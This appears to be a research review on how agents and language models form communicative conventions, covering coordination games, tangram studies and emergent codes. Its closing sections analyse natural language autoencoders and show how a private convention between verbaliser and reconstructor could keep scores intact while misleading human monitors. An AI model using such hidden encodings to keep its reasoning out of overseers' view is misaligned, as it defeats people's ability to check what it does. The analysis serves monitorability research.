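Gessler and colleagues' new version of Overcooked includes kitchens where no fixed way of playing works with every partner, so strangers have to establish a convention as they play. Methods from 2025 and earlier did badly in these kitchens. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) reported much better results from language models that write the players as computer programs. Each model had up to two hours to write a program, test it with its own counterpart, and revise it. The model was told that the goal was to work with partners from other runs, but it had no access to them.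 The finished program then played without further help from the model.

The table gives average scores with the player's own partner and with strangers from other runs of the same method, in two kitchens that require a new convention:

| Method | Small kitchen: own partner / strangers | Wide kitchen: own partner / strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 145 / −81 | 194 / −30 |
| Training on unfamiliar situations | 161 / −55 | 137 / −12 |
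| Other-play | 121 / −3 | 175 / −11 |
| Training with a varied set of partners | 35 / 6 | 95 / 23 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 161 / 155 | 214 / 177 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 / 172 | 231 / 218 |

Some of the programs signal which convention they will use, detect when a partner departs from it, and switch to another. Programs by different models also worked together, which is a harder test. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has one measure for pairing agents from two runs of the same method and another for pairing agents from two different methods. Chirra and colleagues regard success on the first as necessary but not sufficient for working with new partners.

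Earlier in 2026, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues) had found that language models, including GPT-5.2, often settled on arbitrary conventions that unfamiliar partners didn't share, even in simple tasks. Those models wrote each program in a single attempt. The later study used different models and a different procedure. Even under the new procedure, weaker models did worse, and a separate comparison suggested that repeated revision was essential.

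The goal the models received also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest score with the program's own partner, more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between their scores with partners and with strangers. The more capable models were better at both exploiting private conventions and avoiding them.

The results don't show whether the programs learn a stranger's convention or start with compatible ways of establishing one. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so they may write similar procedures for signalling and giving way. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that such shared knowledge may help. This knowledge can't simply be memory of these kitchens, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them, and programs also worked with strangers in two newly designed kitchens.

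Another experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. The partner was a program that follows the conventions human players use to interpret hints. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored an average of 14.9 with this partner, and 20.3 when the model had received a written description of the conventions. The partner scored 21.1 when paired with a copy of itself.

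The models can evidently follow a convention that is described to them. But they were already familiar with these conventions, earning 83% to 89% of the points for recalling them in a separate quiz. Describing newly invented conventions would test receptivity better. To test learning during play, researchers could have the partner follow those new conventions without describing them, so the model would have to infer them from the partner's moves.

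## Do language models form new conventions with each other and with people?

Most of the agents described so far began with no language, so they could win only by building a code. Language models already know English when they start to play. They can also learn from examples in a conversation without any change to their weights, an ability that small networks gained only through long training on changing codes. But because language models already share English, they can succeed without learning a new convention. If a speaker describes a picture as "a man kneeling with one arm raised", the listener may pick it out at once.

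What counts as success depends on what the players can say. If they describe unfamiliar pictures or everyday objects in ordinary words, they form a convention by settling on one short description when many others would work. With only nonsense words or arbitrary symbols, the listener has to guess at first what a message means.

A newcomer who missed the earlier rounds could help show how much the players rely on a convention. If the newcomer understands a message as well as the partner does, the message is a good description that the partner didn't need to learn. If only the partner understands it, the two players have a convention of their own.

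### How people name unfamiliar shapes

Psychologists often study such conventions with tangrams, abstract figures made of a few geometric shapes. One person may see a figure as a dancer and another as a bird, so partners have to agree on a description. They usually start with long descriptions and shorten them as the figures come up again.

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested whether these agreements also affect how people describe figures they have never discussed. In the 151 pairs they analysed, each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played 30 rounds with ten other tangrams, swapping speaker and listener roles after every six rounds. Finally, they described the original 20 again. The tangrams came in groups of three similar figures, so each figure in the game resembled two that the partners never discussed.

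The researchers used a language model to score how close in meaning one partner's description of an undiscussed figure was to the other partner's description of a similar figure. The similarity was 0.03 higher after the game than before, on a scale where identical texts score 1. People also reused more of their wording from the game when a new figure looked more like one they had discussed. A convention for one figure therefore seems to influence how people describe others.

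The effect is small, and part of it could come from practice, since playing any such game may lead people to describe figures more similarly. To check this, Ji and colleagues compared new figures that resembled a frequent target with new figures that resembled a target from a single round. Descriptions seemed to converge slightly more for figures resembling a frequent target, but the evidence is mixed. The 95% interval for the difference just reached zero, while a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured a difference by 15.5 to 1. One group in ten consisted of three copies of the same tangram, so the average may overstate the effect on figures that were really new.

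### Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's GPT-5 play a tangram game. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one person and GPT-5. The pairs played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, in five blocks, and each tangram was the target once per block. After every round, the players saw the right answer and swapped roles. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was a person or a machine, and didn't test new tangrams at the end.

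| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block → last | 81% → 93% | 56% → 99% | 54% → about 70% |
| Words per description, first block → last | 20 → 6 | 58 → 56 | about 30 in the last |
| Overlap in wording, last block | 0.43 | about twice as high | 0.30 |

The last row gives the word overlap between successive descriptions of the same tangram, which is the number of words that appear in both divided by the number of different words across the two.

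The model pairs learned something during the game. GPT-5 pairs were right 56% of the time in the first block and 86% in the second, whereas they would have done well from the start if GPT-5 were simply good at describing tangrams to a copy of itself. GPT-5 could consult the whole conversation, and its speakers largely repeated their earlier wording, so a listener could find the earlier round with almost the same description and look up the answer. A description can work as a label in this way even if it describes the figure badly.

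These labels stayed nearly 60 words long, probably because the models faced no penalty for long messages. People have to type and read every word, which gives them a reason to be brief.

Some of the accuracy may also have come from elimination. Because each tangram was the target once per block, a player who remembered the earlier targets could rule them out. Guessing among the remaining figures would succeed 29% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among all ten. Elimination would be easier for GPT-5, which had access to the full conversation, than for a person.

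Mixed pairs did much worse, and their members described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions compared a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. In model pairs, only 5% did, and most of the rest listed geometric shapes, sometimes along with a comparison. Speakers repeated more of a description after a success than after a failure in every combination of speaker and listener except GPT-5 speaking to a person.

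Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became about as short as people's, and it now repeated successful wording to people too. With the prompt, 59% of partners took it for a person, compared with 12% without it. Yet pairs of a person and GPT-5 became only slightly more accurate and stayed far behind human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt still formed conventions, using short messages.

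The researchers conclude that the ability to form conventions depends on the pair, not the individual, because partners need compatible ways of interpreting the figures. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. GPT-5 was paired with a copy of itself but not with a different model. If two different models also did badly together, the problem would be unfamiliar partners in general, not specifically the pairing of people with machines.

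The mixed pairs may have formed some conventions. Their accuracy rose by about 16 points over the game, compared with 12 for human pairs, but they started much lower. A longer game would show whether the mixed pairs eventually catch up.

Role swapping may have helped the model pairs, since it exposes each player to the other's descriptions of the same figures. According to Jones and colleagues, neither model pairs nor mixed pairs formed conventions in another 2026 experiment, where the same partner was the speaker throughout. But the two experiments also used different pictures, so the comparison doesn't establish that swapping caused the different results.

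### Training models to shorten their descriptions

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) tried to train models to be brief in the way people are. They replaced the pictures with the names of everyday items so poor vision couldn't affect the results. The speaker sees four related items and must describe one of them without using its name. In these tests, the trained model always spoke and GPT-4o-mini always listened. Each of the four items was the target six times, and no new items appeared.

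Without special training, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller models Gemma and Llama didn't become more concise. Their messages often grew longer, and they kept introducing new words for the same item.

The researchers trained Gemma and Llama on 2,000 television scripts. A program searched the scripts for things that characters first mention at length and later more briefly. The models learned to prefer the full form for first mentions and the short form for later ones. They also learned to put a marker before anything they were mentioning again.

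After this training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26% over a game, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. The listener became more accurate at the same time. People playing the speaker ended with messages of 17.3 characters. This figure excludes the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the rules required it.

The models had never trained on this game, so they did learn a general habit of shortening phrases whose words already have the right meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "the mattress that is filled with liquid" becomes "the liquid-filled mattress". But a newcomer would understand either phrase, so the shorter one is little evidence of a new convention.

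The training also gave no reward for being understood. The models learned when people tend to shorten a phrase, but not when a particular listener is ready for a shorter one. Jones and colleagues describe a separate 2025 study that rewarded models for both success and brevity. Those models developed conventions with human listeners, but they too acted only as speakers.

### Reshaping an artificial language

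Players who must use nonsense words can't fall back on familiar descriptions. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, gave players words such as "watopo" for objects that varied in shape, colour and number. Each attribute had three values, giving 27 possible objects. Both players first learned the same unstructured labels for 15 of them. They then took turns as speaker and listener in a game with four candidates, and the speaker could change the labels. Finally, each player alone labelled all 27 objects, including the 12 that had not appeared before.

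The experiment had 15 human pairs, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B and 15 mixed pairs. Llama received the current vocabulary as a list in its prompt, with a note on whether each label had worked last time. Whenever it produced a new label for an object, the label replaced the old one in the list.

Human pairs improved from 52% in the first round to 80% in the fourth. They soon replaced most of the original labels with their own, sometimes repeating part of a word to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. Model pairs coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving.

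Model pairs also gave the same label to different objects more often than human pairs did. In the final labelling test, which covered 27 objects, 62% of the labels from model pairs were distinct (about 17 labels), compared with 84% for human pairs (about 23). A label shared by two objects is ambiguous only when both are among the candidates, so the game put limited pressure on the models to remove ambiguities.

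In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study, mixed pairs were right 66% of the time, and their languages resembled those of human pairs more than those of model pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues treat this as successful communication, emphasising that the pairs could communicate at all. Jones and colleagues describe their mixed pairs, which were right about 70% of the time, as failing, emphasising that they did worse than two people. The scores don't support such different verdicts. Guessing would give 25% with the four candidates in the artificial-language game and 10% with the ten in the tangram game, so the scores after correcting for guessing are 55% and 67%, respectively.

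The tasks also differ in ways that could help a mixed pair. Llama received each object as a list of attributes, so it couldn't see the object differently from its partner, and both players began with the same labels. In the tangram game, the players had to reconcile two ways of seeing a figure before they could agree on a name.

The 12 new objects tested whether players could extend their language. Pairs with more structured languages gave the new objects labels that were more consistent with their labels for the old ones. But nobody had to interpret these new labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a partner would have understood them.

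### Building a code from meaningless symbols

In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4-mini played 200 rounds with no starting vocabulary. The eight objects were red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. One copy always spoke and the other always listened. Both saw the same four candidates, and the speaker sent a short string of letters. No one has run the speaker test on the Symbolic Behaviour Benchmark, and this is the closest published experiment to it because a model has to make a code during play with its weights frozen.

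The researchers varied how the agents stored what they had learned. Every agent saw the last 20 rounds. Some agents could also keep a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after each round. The table gives accuracy over the last 50 rounds, where guessing would give 25%:

| Number of possible messages | Last 20 rounds only | With a private notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
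| 25 | 75% | 87% |
| 64 | 58% | 76% |

With eight messages for eight objects, a pair that gave two objects the same message early on could fix this only by finding the one message still unused, and it rarely did. With 25 messages, the speaker could just pick a new one.

Keeping notes helped agents more than seeing a longer record of past rounds. With 64 possible messages, agents without notebooks scored 52% whether they saw the last 20 rounds or the last 40, while agents with notebooks scored 94% when they saw only the last ten. Each figure comes from a single run.

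With 27 possible messages, however, agents scored about 65% with or without notebooks. Agents that kept their notes as a fixed list of ten entries did worse, at 53%, because they let old and contradictory entries pile up. A public table of successful messages, which the program compiled for both players, gave the best result, 83%, but this meant the program did part of the agents' work of keeping the code consistent. Each score is an average of three runs.

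Most of the codes were lists of whole messages with no reusable parts. In one run, however, the speaker wrote down separate letters for colours, shapes and sizes, and planned to mention size only when necessary. Notebooks also allowed some speakers to reassign an old message to a different object, which made the listener's notes wrong and lowered the score late in the game.

These results are evidence that a language model can make a usable code within one session, but the skill is limited. A listener with a perfect memory would know a consistent code once every object had been the target, which takes about 22 rounds on average. A code that conveyed only colour and shape would score 79%, so most of the averages above could be reached without a complete code. The same eight objects appeared throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether the code extends to new objects.

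*Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) tests this with a benchmark about quantities. The speaker sees a picture of objects in rows or grids and sends up to eight characters from A, B, C, 0, 1, 2, + and \*. The listener then picks the matching picture out of four. The players first develop a code freely, then practise with feedback on new kinds of object and larger numbers. Finally, they take a test without feedback on further new objects and numbers. In the human study, each player kept the same role throughout.

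Ten pairs of people got 87% of the test questions right, and the best neural network got 72%. When a question involved both a new object and a new number, people scored 69% and the best network 62%. Most of the human pairs used a positional code for the kind of object and the numbers of rows and columns, which worked until a picture needed more than eight characters. One pair rediscovered the base-three number system that the designers had used to generate the pictures.

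People spent 30 to 90 minutes working out their code together before the researchers separated them, so they could agree on it in ordinary language. Lewis's original puzzle rules out this advantage, and the networks lacked it because they had to develop their code through training.

The rules of Math Takes Two also exclude models trained on human language, so Cooper and Cooper tested none. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had language models label new objects but didn't have anyone decode the labels. Talebirad and colleagues had language models invent a code but used no new objects. None of the three experiments tested both abilities together in language models, but a version of Math Takes Two adapted for them could.

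### Private conventions in explanations of a model's internal states

A private convention can cause problems for a new partner, and it could also mislead people who read messages between models to check what an AI system is doing. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces messages of this kind. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. In an NLA, one model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in a short English explanation. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from the explanation alone.

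Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, analyses this as a referential game in its generative form. The verbaliser is the speaker, the reconstructor is the listener and the activation is the target. The roles never swap. Training reduces the average of

loss = 1 − cos(AR(z), h)

where h is the activation, z is the explanation, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on what a person would understand from z.

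Suppose an NLA works well, and then its verbaliser starts swapping the words "Python" and "JavaScript" in every explanation. If the reconstructor swaps them back, it recovers the activations exactly as well as before, but a person reading the explanations would be wrong about every conversation that involved either language.

Denamganaï proves the general case. Let AV be the verbaliser and let σ be any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one, without ever turning two texts into the same one. If the verbaliser applies σ and the reconstructor reverses it, then

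(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where the step on the right happens first. The two changes cancel out, so every measure of reconstruction stays the same. As in Lewis's smallest game, no score for the pair can reveal whether an outsider shares its convention.

The proof shows that good reconstruction doesn't rule out a private convention, but not that training is likely to produce one. Both models start as copies of a model already trained on English, and they first train on explanations written by another language model, so further training would have to move them away from ordinary meanings.

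An experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, which Denamganaï cites, shows that training doesn't necessarily correct bad explanations. They started one NLA with deliberately implausible explanations. After training, it captured 68% of the variation in the activations, nearly matching the 70% captured by a standard NLA. However, a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. The two NLAs aren't relabelled versions of each other, but their similar scores show that reconstruction depends only weakly on believable claims.

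### Do private conventions explain the failures?

Denamganaï tested what a reader can learn from real explanations, using published NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 96 conversations and for Gemma-3-12B on 93. A reader received an explanation and had to rank a true account of the conversation above as many as eight false ones. Each false account changed one or two details, for example by turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one.

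An edited account can sound slightly odd, so a reader might spot the true one without using the explanation. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with explanations from the wrong conversations and measured how much the right explanation added:

gain = (score − score with wrong explanation) / (1 − score with wrong explanation)

A language model gained 12% for Qwen and 26% for Gemma from reading the explanations, compared with nearly 100% from reading the conversation itself. The explanations were much more useful for telling one conversation from another, with a gain of 73% for Qwen. They conveyed the general subject but little of the detail that separates a true account from a similar false one.

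If a private convention had caused this failure, the reconstructor should have done much better, because it had trained with the verbaliser and would have learned the convention. Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a reader by comparing the numbers it produced for the explanation with those it produced for each account. It gained only about 18% for Qwen and 22% for Gemma, and had no significant gain once the true account was paraphrased. So the explanations mostly lacked the detail, or at least didn't express it in a form that even the reconstructor could use.

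The NLAs may still have some private conventions. Denamganaï tested for them by having each NLA's reconstructor read the other NLA's explanations. The two reconstructors gained almost exactly the same amount from Qwen's explanations. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's, which Denamganaï takes as evidence that the Gemma pair shares conventions an outsider misses. But when the true accounts were paraphrased, Gemma's own reconstructor did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï can't explain this reversal.

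This comparison is harder to interpret because Gemma's reconstructor comes from a larger model and may work better with any explanation. That would exaggerate its advantage with Gemma's explanations and could hide an advantage that Qwen's reconstructor has with Qwen's. Testing each NLA with several outside reconstructors would help separate private conventions from differences in the reconstructors' general ability.

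Another experiment tested whether the explanations reveal something that can't be determined from the conversation alone, namely whether a hint caused a model's answer. The two models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and Denamganaï asked each question again without it to check whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could partly detect the hint's influence in the activations, scoring between 0.72 and 0.87 on a measure where chance is 0.5. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The reconstructors also recovered little of this information from the explanations, so the explanations are unlikely to have expressed it in a private code.

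### The proposed remedy

Denamganaï traces the lack of detail to the training game. The loss only compares each reconstruction with a single activation, so the explanation doesn't have to rule out false accounts. Denamganaï proposes adding a discriminative game, in which a listener uses the explanation to tell a true account from similar false ones. Training would then reward the verbaliser for including the details that distinguish them. This could start from the existing NLAs, but no one has yet reported testing it.

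The new game would address missing detail more directly than it would address private conventions. A listener trained together with the verbaliser could learn to reverse the swap of "Python" and "JavaScript" in the explanations while reading the accounts normally, and the pair would win this game too. A listener with fixed weights that understands ordinary English would prevent this, because the verbaliser would have to use words in their usual sense to win. Training with several different readers might also help, as adding a third agent did for pairs that had developed idiolects.
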